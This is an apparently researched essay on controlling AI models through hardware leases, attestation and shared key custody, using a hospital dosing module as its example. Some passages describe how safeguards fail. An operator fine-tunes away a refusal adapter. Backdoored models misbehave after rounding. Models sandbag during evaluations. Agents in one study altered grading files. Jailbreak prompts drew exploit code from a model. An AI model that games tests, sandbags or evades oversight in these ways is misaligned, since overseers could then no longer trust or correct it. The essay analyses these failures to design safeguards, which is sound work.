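How long a module keeps working after the issuer decides to withdraw it depends on the length of the lease and on any grace period, during which the module still runs while the server tries to renew. Suppose each lease lasts 24 hours, the grace period lasts six, and servers try to renew only when the lease runs out. The hospital can use the module for another 30 hours if the issuer decides just after a renewal, but only for the six hours of grace if the issuer decides just before a renewal is due. If the decision comes at a random moment, the hospital has 18 hours on average, made up of 12 hours of remaining lease and six of grace.

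Suppose the issuer's server fails for 12 hours. If a hospital's lease runs out in the first six hours, its grace period ends before the server returns, and its module stops. A hospital whose lease runs out later is still within its grace period when the server returns. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, a quarter of the modules (6/24) stop, for three hours on average.

For a lease of length *L*, a grace period *G* and an outage *D*, all in hours:

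longest exposure = *L* + *G*

average exposure = *L*/2 + *G*

share of servers stopped = (*D* − *G*)/*L*

The share is zero if the outage is shorter than the grace period, and it cannot exceed one.

| Lease | Grace | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Servers stopped by a 12-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours | 100% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours | 50% |
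| 24 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours | 18 hours | 25% |
| 7 days | 6 hours | 174 hours | 90 hours | 4% |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | None |

If the grace period stays the same, a shorter lease reduces exposure but causes more hospitals to lose the module during an outage. Halving the lease from 24 to 12 hours doubles the number. But the issuer can also change the grace period. Compared with the original arrangement, a 12-hour lease with 12 hours' grace has the same average exposure and a shorter maximum, and no hospital loses the module in a 12-hour outage. Hospitals must renew twice as often, which is easy for those online but would be a burden for one that keeps its server off the network and has somebody carry each licence in by hand.

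The averages are too optimistic for a determined operator. If the issuer allows early renewal, a hospital that expects revocation can renew every hour and always have nearly 30 hours left. An operator can stockpile more time if new licences add to an existing allowance, as they do in the embedded off-switch. Petrie discusses this stockpiling in the firmware design and suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. An issuer planning for the worst case should use the longest exposure and make each new lease replace the previous one.

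With a cooperative hospital, the issuer can shorten the exposure by sending an explicit refusal that cancels the grace period. An uncooperative operator can block the refusal and make it look like an outage, so the issuer has to assume that such an operator will get the whole grace period.

An outage can also start at the customer's end. If renewal requires fresh attestation, a routine update can make the hospital's server fail the check, and six hours may not be enough to get the new configuration approved on a weekend. For the embedded off-switch, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying a storage device. He would also keep encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips.

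### What keeps running after a lapse

The designers also have to decide what the hospital's model does after the lease and grace period end. Proposals for licensing chips usually have the chip shut down or slow down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions reduced capacity, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions severe slowdowns. Slowing a chip makes sense when the danger is a large training run, because it limits how much training the chip can do in a given time. Bad dosing advice is just as dangerous when the model produces it slowly, so slowing the chip would do little to protect patients.

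Failure is less disruptive with a capability artifact, because the dosing module stops while the base model continues to write discharge letters. But the base model may still answer dosing questions, and its wrong answers could be as fluent as the robot story that GRAM wrote with its alien module off. The approved software should therefore tell doctors that the module is off and refuse dosing questions instead of passing them to the base model. A hospital that wants to protect its patients has good reason to leave that refusal in place.

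*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more formal fallback called a baseline ruleset, which it compares to a bill of rights for the chip's owner. After a licence lapses, the chip would still run small or specifically approved workloads, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. A hospital could keep an older, weaker model for emergencies, whatever the issuer decided. But nobody can reliably force the owner to update the baseline, so any loophole in it may be permanent. The approved model could also turn out to be dangerous years later.

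When a restraint artifact's lease lapses, continuing with the base model is the worst outcome, because the model then runs without the safeguard. An attacker could cause this at every hospital at once by disabling the issuer's server. The lapse must therefore block the base model too. With both sealed in the TEE, one lease can cover them, and the software must generate text only while the restraint is active. The TEE should also keep an outdated refusal adapter attached until a newer one is ready, since old restraints are usually better than none.

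This makes outages more damaging. In the 12-hour example, a quarter of the hospitals with a dosing module would lose their dosing advice, but a quarter of those with a leased refusal adapter would lose the whole model, including discharge letters. An issuer can reduce the damage by allowing longer grace periods or approving a weaker model as a fallback. Where stopping the model could hurt patients, the issuer has to accept a longer exposure window or not use the model in that role.

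### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation stops future authorised use but doesn't affect a decrypted copy that has left the protected hardware, because that copy runs without renewing its lease. The Agentic AI Foundation's article points out that making such a copy may not require a break-in if the software the issuer approved includes a function for exporting weights.

Revocation also cannot undo what another model has learned from the module's answers. Li and colleagues measured 72 tokens a second on a protected GPU. At that rate, one server could generate 7.8 million tokens in the 30 hours after the issuer decides to withdraw the module. That is about fifteen times as much text as GRAM's attackers had, though of a different kind, so even a short delay may give another model enough time to copy the module.

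*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, would put stricter limits on releasing information such as a model's raw scores for possible next words, which are more useful than the finished text to someone trying to imitate the model. It also targets replayed and rolled-back requests, because an operator who can reset a query counter can collect extra training data. The draft does not restrict ordinary answers, which the hospital must receive for the module to be useful.

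Those answers also outlast the lease. If the dosing module was wrong for a month before anybody noticed, its advice is already in prescriptions and patients' records. The hospital has to find those patients and check their doses, which is much easier if it logged which answers came from the module.

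## What the credential proves about the model's behaviour

Suppose the hospital traces a wrong dose to a particular afternoon. Its records show that the dosing module had a valid lease and that the server had passed attestation that morning. Both records can be accurate even though the dose was wrong, because they establish only that the issuer released an approved file to an approved environment. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the general point that a credential can verify what an AI agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

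The credential is evidence of how the model behaves only if two further conditions hold. The module must run with the same base model, numerical precision, prompt, tools and software as when it was tested, and the test results must predict what the model does with real doctors' questions.

### An unchanged adapter on a changed base model

The scores in this example of a refusal adapter are invented. When a user asks a forbidden dosing question, the base model gives answering a score of 3 and refusing a score of 1. The adapter adds 4 to refusing, so the model refuses, 5 to 3. The hospital then fine-tunes the base model on its own discharge letters, which happens to add 3 to answering. The model now answers, 6 to 5, even though the adapter is still attached and its lease is still valid.

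Leaving out the fixed scale, a layer that used to compute *Wx* + *BAx* now computes

(*W* + *D*)*x* + *BAx*

where *D* is the change from fine-tuning. The files for *A* and *B* are the same as before, so their hash is too. An operator could also do this on purpose. Anyone who had reconstructed *BA* from the corrections that a TEE sends out could set *D* to −*BA*, and the adapter would then run on every query with no effect.

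An issuer that signs only the adapter will not detect either change. To cover the whole combination, the issuer signs a hash of all the hashes:

*c* = *H*(*H*(base model) ‖ *H*(adapter) ‖ *H*(prompt) ‖ …)

A change to any piece changes *c*.

| | Combination as tested | After fine-tuning the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the adapter | 41fb… | 41fb… |
| Hash of the base model | 7c1e… | d09a… |
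| Signature over the adapter alone | Valid | Valid |
| Signature over the combination | Valid | Invalid |
| Forbidden dosing question | Refuses | Answers |

An invalid signature shows that something changed, but not whether the change did any harm. The hospital would also see an invalid signature after a fine-tuning run that left the refusals intact, and would have to pay for a new test to find out whether the model still refused as before.

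The check also depends on which software computes the base model's hash. In PKUS, the base model runs on a GPU that the operator controls, so the operator's software could report the old hash while running the new weights. The combined signature is weak evidence of which weights are running unless the approved software loads the base model inside the TEE and hashes it there.

### A certificate for a tested combination

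*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) built most of such a certificate. The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's files, which stops the developer from training the model on the test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score. When a user connects to the model, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the audited one, and stops if it does not. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

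The test hardware had too little memory for the full version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, so Schnabl and colleagues rounded each weight to four bits. A signed record links the rounded model to the original. They suggest that a developer could run the full model and offer the audit of the rounded one as a valid approximation.

The reported results are a reason for caution. On a general-knowledge test, the rounded model scored 51.4 per cent, or 57.4 per cent excluding replies the software could not read. At higher precision the model scored 58.9 per cent, and its published score with five worked examples in the prompt is 66.7 per cent. The rounded model's summaries were also less similar to the reference summaries, scoring 0.47 against 0.58. Changing the prompt therefore seems to matter at least as much as changing the precision, and a certificate that covers only the weights would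 not show that the prompt had changed.

Rounding can also hide an attack. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after rounding, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent. An issuer should certify only the exact version that the auditor tested.

For the hospital, a fuller certificate might contain these entries.

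| Entry | What it records | What the issuer would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hash of the weights at the precision in use | Fine-tuning or rounding |
| Artifact | Hash of the dosing module, and its strength | A replaced or weakened module |
| Prompt | Hash of the standing instructions | A new instruction to ignore dose limits |
| Tools | Names, versions and permissions | New access to the prescribing system |
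| Software | Attestation measurement and sampling settings | A program that skips the module |
| Evaluation | Hashes of the test code and questions, version and scores | A pass on an older, easier test |
| Permitted uses | Draft doses for children, which a pharmacist must check | Use on a ward without a pharmacist |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 | Test results that are out of date |

The certificate's expiry date is separate from the lease. The hospital might renew its lease every day for a year while people discover new ways to make the model give bad advice. The expiry date forces somebody to test the combination again.

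Software can compare the hashes in a certificate automatically, but it cannot tell from a hash whether a pharmacist reviewed the answer. A tool's hash can also stay the same when the data it uses changes. If the model looks up doses in a drug database, for example, a wrong entry will affect its answers without altering any of the programs. The certificate could include a version number for the database, but every change to the database would then require a new check.

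Sharif proposes a standard format for part of this information: a chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any rounding, the deployment and each output. Every record after the first contains the hash of the previous one, so a reviewer can trace an answer back to the model and its training data. The record for an answer includes a time, a sequence number, and hashes of the question, the answer and the weights. The format has no fields for an adapter, tools, the version of an evaluation or permitted uses. The draft was only an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired in October 2026.

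### What a passed test predicts

A perfect score on a short test leaves a lot of room for error. If a model gives dangerous advice on a share *p* of questions, its chance of passing *n* independent test questions without a mistake is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that gives dangerous advice in about 0.6 per cent of its answers still has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 500-question test without an error. At 500 queries a day, it would give dangerous advice about three times a day. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would require about 30,000 questions. These figures hold only if the test questions resemble the ones doctors ask, including their abbreviations, omissions and unusual patients.

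Short tests are also poor at detecting a substituted model. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, a 24-item test of their decisions about what an agent should be allowed to do. Both models gave the same answer to every item. A longer test might have separated them, but any fixed test covers only the behaviour it samples. Comparing hashes of the weights would distinguish the models immediately, but would not show which one gives better advice.

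Schnabl and colleagues keep the test questions secret, which prevents a developer from preparing the model for them. Secrecy does not help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, because the signed statement would then accurately record a misleading score. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations as one reason audits can fail.

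### An operator who fine-tunes before deployment

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, following the method of the earlier hardware review. The ratings cover four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model), each at three levels of capability. The hospital in the example is both a deployer and a fine-tuner. The table gives the ratings against fine-tuners for the 11 mechanisms that Ansari considers relevant to them.

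| Mechanism | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | | | |
| Evaluation reports | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Attestation of a model running in a TEE | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Signed records of tool use | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Hardware certificate for each output | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Inspecting the model's written reasoning | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
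| **Enforcement** | | | |
| Output filters | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Action permissions, tool sandboxes and off-switches | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| **Monitoring** | | | |
| Counting reasoning tokens | Not applicable | Partial | Partial |
| Classifying what the model is used for | Not applicable | Partial | Inadequate |

The other nine, which include customer identity checks, licensing and rate limits, don't address fine-tuning at all.

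Enforcement that depends on the model's own behaviour does badly, because a fine-tuner can train that behaviour away. A separate program that screens answers, a sandbox outside the model or a provider's power to suspend an account can survive fine-tuning, but only if the fine-tuner doesn't also control the platform. Ansari gives these external controls no credit in the ratings, and says that a reader who counted them would rate some of the mechanisms higher. The hospital does control its platform, so it could remove an answer filter as easily as it could retrain the model, unless the filter and the model were both inside the TEE.

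Verification does better because it can identify which model is running. The fine-tuned base model in the example would have the wrong hash, regardless of what it had learned to say. However, the top row of the table is too generous, because present evaluation reports depend on the honesty of whoever publishes them, and an adversary could test one model and deploy another. Ansari says this rating should be reconsidered and thinks cryptographic proof of evaluation results still needs research and development. The TEE ratings are also odd, since attestation should not work better against a more capable adversary. These ratings are one author's judgements, and the second rater checked only a sample from a separate set, which rated how ready each mechanism is.

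### Joining the action log to the machine

An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through other software, can keep a signed log of what it did, who authorised it and what happened. The same software usually writes and signs the log, so a hospital that had replaced the model could still produce a perfectly valid one. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes composite attestation, which joins the log to evidence from the hardware. For each action, the machine's security chip signs three things together:

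Sign(*m*, *H*(outcome), *n*)

Here *m* stands for the machine's measurements, "outcome" is the result in the log, and *n* is a fresh challenge from the reviewer. An operator who later changes the outcome can't reuse the signature.

The reviewer uses the log to judge whether an action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and uses the hardware evidence to judge the platform separately. The platform is attested if its measurements match the approved ones, contested if they differ, and expired if the evidence is too old. If the hospital's log shows an authorised dosing answer but the platform is contested, the inspector has a reason to investigate the log even though it shows no problem.

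Sokolov tested the protocol on four cases, using a software imitation of a security chip. The protocol labelled the correct state as attested, a changed model measurement as contested and a replayed signature as expired, and it rejected a forged outcome. The model measurement was a placeholder and did not come from an actual model file. The experiment shows that the protocol can tell these cases apart, but it does not test whether real hardware would withstand an operator trying to deceive it.

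Measuring a real model takes extra engineering. Start-up measurements normally cover the firmware and operating system, but a model is a data file that a program loads later. The approved program has to hash the weights before using them, add the hash to the machine's measurements, and prevent anyone from changing the weights between hashing and use. It also has to record any adapter it later attaches or merges into the base model. Linux already has a system for measuring files after start-up. For models too large to hash in one piece, Sharif suggests hashing each layer separately and combining the results. The reviewer also needs a list of the correct measurements for every approved combination.

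Even with all of this, an inspector may not be able to reproduce the answer. Language models usually choose among likely words at random, so the same question can produce different replies. Sokolov notes that repeating an answer exactly would require a record of the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator. It would also require the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The signature can still show that a particular answer was paired with a particular machine state, which is often what an investigation needs.

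### Attaching identity to authority

A certificate for exact weights suits a hospital that updates its model twice a year, but it is a poor fit for an agent that learns as it works, because the hash is out of date after the first update. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies an agent by the hash of a signed statement, *S*, which contains the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and a ceiling on its authority. Anyone can recompute this hash when the agent starts, and it stays the same when the agent's weights, memory or skills change.

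A gate outside the model checks every action the agent proposes. It looks at the effect of the action, such as reading a secret or changing a policy file, and ignores what the agent calls it. The gate allows an action π only if

*A*(π) ⊑ ℓ

where *A*(π) is the gate's estimate of everything the action could do, ℓ is the ceiling and ⊑ means "exercises no more authority than". The estimate also has to cover combinations. An agent might have permission to read patient records and to send email, but not to email the records to somebody. Anything that raises the ceiling requires a new signature, which changes the identity hash. The agent can lower its own ceiling without one.

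The main theorem limits the chance that any of *n* checked actions exceeds the ceiling:

P(at least one excess) ≤ δ_A(*n*) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the gate underestimates an action's effect at least once. The second is the chance that somebody bypasses the gate through a flaw in the system, and the last is the chance that somebody substitutes a different statement with the same hash. The formula does not depend on anything the agent learns, so an agent whose learned model of its limits is completely wrong is no more likely to exceed them. This holds only if the learning parts of the agent cannot alter the statement, the signatures or the gate, and every action passes through the gate. Anderson's panel set much the same requirements for its reference monitor.

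In practice, the size of the first term matters most. Qin and colleagues tried 32 times to get forbidden actions past four versions of the gate.

| What the gate examined | Forbidden actions allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 75% |
| Forbidden text within the action | 50% |
| The file that the path leads to | 25% |
| The file that the program opens as it runs | 0% |

The last result is less conclusive than it looks, because the eight techniques tried on four targets had the same rates on every target and so amount to about eight separate tests. The researchers also built the last version after the technique that defeated the earlier ones was known. Qin and colleagues say that nobody has a reliable gate for unrestricted programs, and that in general no method can decide everything an arbitrary program will do. They expect the approach to work with a limited set of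 structured actions.

The gate stopped real misbehaviour in a small experiment. Two language models with about seven billion weights each had to repair faulty programs, and in some runs they were repeatedly told that their repairs had failed. Without the gate, one model tried to alter the files used to grade its work in 27 per cent of runs, and the other in 31 per cent. Each model did so in all 12 runs on its worst task. With the gate, no such change went through. On one task, a model found the honest repair in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and 9 of 12 without it. On the worst tasks, no run produced an honest repair, with or without the gate.

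A gate limits the model's actions but not its abilities. It could stop the hospital's agent from entering a prescription, but it would not stop the agent from telling a doctor the wrong dose, because displaying text is the same action on the computer whether the dose is right or wrong. A missing capability module limits both actions and abilities, to the extent that the base model lacks the knowledge. In the removal test, a gate does no better than a refusal adapter, because an operator can leave the gate out.

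The two controls could still complement each other, since a gate could restrict which systems the model can change while the capability module is in use. The gate would keep working as the agent learned, but the hospital would need new tests to check whether the agent's advice was still sound.

Qin and colleagues designed the gate to protect an operator from its own agent, so the operator holds the key that can raise the ceiling. To constrain the hospital, an issuer would have to hold that key itself and, as with a refusal adapter, seal the gate and the model in the same TEE.

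## Who issues the credential and who can withdraw it

The software that guards the dosing module accepts any licence with a valid signature, whether the signer acted on evidence, under a court order or after a bribe. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides whether the hospital keeps the module, whatever the contract says. For this reason, *Resourced Authority* counts key custody among its basic trust assumptions.

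### Slow decisions and fast enforcement

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme) separates a slow loop from a fast one. In the slow loop, people decide once per period whether an AI agent may keep running. If they approve, the key holder signs a licence that names the model, a budget, a start and end date, and the policy. In the fast loop, the chip counts each query against the budget and halts the agent when the budget or the period runs out. The fast loop works offline, so unlike in the 2023 leasing demonstration, a query never has to wait for the people who made the decision.

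This separation makes it practical for a committee to hold the key. Five people won't meet every day to renew a 24-hour lease, but they could meet every three months to sign a mandate that lets an automatic service issue the daily leases. If the five had to sign each lease themselves, a deadlock would end the hospital's access within a day or so. Under a mandate, the module keeps running until the three months end, unless somebody has the power to stop it sooner.

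Chandra and colleagues would let the people whom an agent affects make the slow decision. Supporters and objectors each stake amounts *c* of a special currency, and a side's weight is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Five supporters who stake 4 each have a combined weight of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector who stakes 36 has a weight of 36, so the agent runs, even though the objector staked more than the supporters' total of 20. No amount of support can raise a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set. The researchers exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from this method, and they have no solution yet for an agent that wins over the voters who decide its budget. Doctors and patients might reasonably vote on whether a model drafts discharge letters, but the dosing module is a poor subject for a vote because a wrong dose can kill a child.

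### Four possible key holders

Nobody seems to have compared the possible key holders in practice, so the entries below are judgements.

| Key holder | Incentive | Speed | Answers to | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep paying customers, avoid scandal | Hours | Customers, through contracts | Bankruptcy, a takeover or a government order |
| Regulator | Prevent harm, avoid blame | Days to months, unless it has emergency powers | Courts and the legislature | Political pressure, too few engineers |
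| Independent escrow agent | Protect its fee and reputation | Hours, if the contract names the event | Both sides, through the contract | Theft of the key, dependence on whoever pays |
| Any three of five holders | Mixed | As slow as the third holder to agree | Each to its own members or owners | Deadlock, collusion, blurred responsibility |

The developer would probably hear of a dosing fault first, because complaints from every hospital reach it. But it loses revenue by withdrawing the module, and it could use the same key to force through a price rise. A regulator has no sales to lose, but it gets more blame for a visible injury than for a treatment that never happened, so it may refuse a credential too readily.

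An escrow agent works best when the dispute is about a plain fact, such as whether the developer has gone bankrupt or a certificate has expired. It is poorly suited to judging whether a module's advice is dangerous. If any of these three is the only holder, a single stolen key or court order is enough to take control of every hospital's module.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the developer, the health regulator, an escrow company, a hospital association and a patients' group each hold a key. The protected software contains all five public keys and accepts a mandate only if at least three holders have signed it. With *n* holders and a threshold of *t* signatures:

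compromised holders needed to issue falsely = *t*

refusals needed to block renewal = *n* − *t* + 1

If any three of five keyholders can issue or renew a credential, it takes three refusals to block a renewal and three stolen keys to issue a credential fraudulently. A higher threshold would protect better against theft but make renewals easier to block, and a lower one would do the opposite. The percentages below assume that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when a renewal is due, and a 5 per cent chance of having lost its key to an attacker.

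| Signatures required | Refusals that block renewal | Compromised holders who can issue falsely | Chance that absences block renewal | Chance that an attacker can issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

These figures hold only if the holders fail independently. If three of them are in the same country, one government can order all three to refuse or to sign, and the five holders protect the hospital no better than one would. The same is true if they all bought the same signing device and it has a flaw.

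The signatures control permission, but somebody also has the key that decrypts the module, and that person could release it alone. Secret sharing splits this key too. Let *s* be the key, choose *a* and *b* at random, and define

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

The first holder gets *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any three values determine the curve and therefore *s*, but two values are consistent with every possible *s* and so reveal nothing about it. With *s* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the five shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42, and the first three give the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic. Each holder can check the hospital's attestation itself and send its share directly to the TEE, so no holder sees the whole key.

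None of this restrains the developer much, because it made the module and presumably keeps a readable copy, which it could give to a favoured customer without anyone's approval. Shared custody does more to protect the hospital from an arbitrary refusal, and everyone else from a single corrupt custodian. Even that protection requires the holders to share control of the list of approved software, because anyone who can edit the list alone can approve a version that exports the module.

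A three-of-five rule is also awkward when the developer finds a dosing fault outside working hours and has to persuade two other holders before it can stop anything. The mandate could let any one holder pause the daily leases for 72 hours, after which they would resume unless three holders voted to end them. *Resourced Authority* recommends a similar arrangement, in which a halt begins a review with due process instead of shutting the agent down permanently. The mandate would need to limit repeated pauses, or one holder could keep a hospital's system offline indefinitely.

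### What a withdrawable credential makes possible

A developer with a foreign customer can now offer either an account on its own servers or a copy of the weights. A sealed module lets the customer keep its records in its own building without the developer handing over a readable model. This is probably the best commercial argument for the scheme, because neither existing option protects both the records and the model. A government could offer an ally the same arrangement, as the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023.

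Leases also suit staged access, meaning release to a few vetted users before everyone else. The US government staged access in June 2026, when it relaxed its order against Anthropic's models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A list of accounts is enough to stage access on a provider's own servers. For local copies, the issuer could keep a list of approved machines and add to it as confidence grows.

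An issuer that relies on restraint artifacts would have to seal the base model too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 for local use, those safeguards would be restraint artifacts. A customer who removed them would have something close to Mythos 5, unless the base model was also inside the TEE.

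The same episode shows why an issuer may need to withdraw a faulty version. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Every customer got the fix at once because every request passes through Anthropic's service. A hospital with a local copy might run the old version for years. If the copy needed a lease to run, the issuer could set a date after which it renews leases only for the corrected version.

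### The shut-off of June 2026

The order that preceded this fix is the clearest case so far of a government using a developer's control over a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The ban on access by foreign nationals took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

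The order affected more than foreign customers. The US National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5, was also affected, according to Nextgov. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens.

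The government and the company disagree about whether the order was justified. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, 2026). Another blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

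Hardware-bound leases might have made the order narrower by letting the government keep approved machines running, including its own. But the order concerned people's nationality, and a chip cannot verify who is using the machine.

Leases would also have extended the order's reach. A letter to the developer would not have affected a hospital abroad that had already downloaded an ordinary model. With a 24-hour lease and six hours' grace, the hospital would have lost its module by Saturday night, even though it kept patients' records on its own servers. A key holder who can withdraw a dangerous module can also withdraw a safe one for political reasons, so what the law lets governments demand of key holders matters a great deal.

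### What the law requires and permits

Under EU law, some developers already need to be able to take an AI system out of use. Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that doesn't comply with the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the organisations using it where applicable. If the responsible company doesn't act in time, Article 79 allows national authorities to restrict, withdraw or recall the system themselves.

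The duty in Article 20 does not apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 postponed most high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. A dosing module would probably count as part of a medical device and fall under the later date.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the hospital's base model, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

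None of these articles requires a hardware lock, but a lease would give a developer a practical way to comply, which it otherwise lacks once customers have the files. It might also lead regulators to expect more. The July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), include a ban on AI systems that produce child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. When users get round a system's safeguards, the corrections the developer must make depend partly on how it released the system, for instance as open source. That passage covers only this ban, but the same reasoning suggests that a developer that keeps a key may have to use it.

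The legal position in the United States is much less settled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two grounds for the June order, a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The law firm calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress. A customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeds the government's powers.

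Sending weights abroad looks more like an ordinary export. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. A developer that ships a sealed module to a foreign hospital therefore shouldn't assume that encryption exempts it from export control.

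American chip licences for China already include a restriction that an encrypted, hardware-bound model component could help enforce. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes terms that bar a firm that rents out computing on the chips from passing weights trained on them to users the licence doesn't name, unless the Commerce Department approves. Enforcement currently relies on the firm's word and on inspections.

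China sorts technology exports into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and may export the rest after registering the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The rules define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation, so putting a sealed module in a foreign hospital would probably count as one. The developer would then need a licence if the official catalogue listed the technology as restricted.

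### The case against

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to models can make their use less safe, because people who can't get a model openly may turn to unsupervised tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation. Poorer countries would suffer most. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. In other countries, an openly released model small enough to run on ordinary servers may be the only way to have AI under local control, and a lease would take much of that control away.

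The evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere is suggestive at best. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both findings show that people evade rules, but neither measures how many hospitals would abandon a licensed module for an unlicensed one.

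Gomes supports hardware controls. The paper recommends releasing weights widely and having chips record and check how people use them, starting with three rules: signed records of large training runs, a ban on unauthorised copies of the most capable models, and periodic check-ins. A leased artifact goes further by withholding part of the model.

Even so, Gomes takes seriously the danger that a government could use chip controls to watch or shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including a competitor's business or legitimate research. Gomes also cites other work on the risk that a remote off-switch could deter even allies from buying the chips. After June 2026, a foreign health ministry would have good reason to ask about these risks before signing a lease.

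Vendor lock-in is a more ordinary and perhaps more likely risk. Once doctors depend on the module, the issuer can raise the price at renewal. If the module opens only on one manufacturer's chips, the hospital can't buy its next server from anyone else. Gomes warns that proprietary controls could entrench the leading suppliers in this way.

Research would suffer too. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for tampering because anybody could download the weights and alter them. Outside researchers would need the issuer's permission to run the removal test on a sealed module, so the issuer, which has the most to lose from a bad result, would choose the testers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, but it gives no such right to a university group that suspects a fault.

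The scheme does not cover older hardware. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, when governments tolerated old uses for years while setting stricter standards for new production. The comparison suits capability modules better than restraints, because an issuer can refuse to send a module to an old chip but cannot stop an unrestrained model from running on one.

### Limits on the issuer

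Defenders of the scheme can answer several of these objections by restricting what the issuer may do. Gomes proposes open standards for attestation and verification, with manufacturers free to patent their own designs. A hospital could then change chip suppliers and keep its module, but it would still have only one source for the module, which is the larger part of the lock-in problem.

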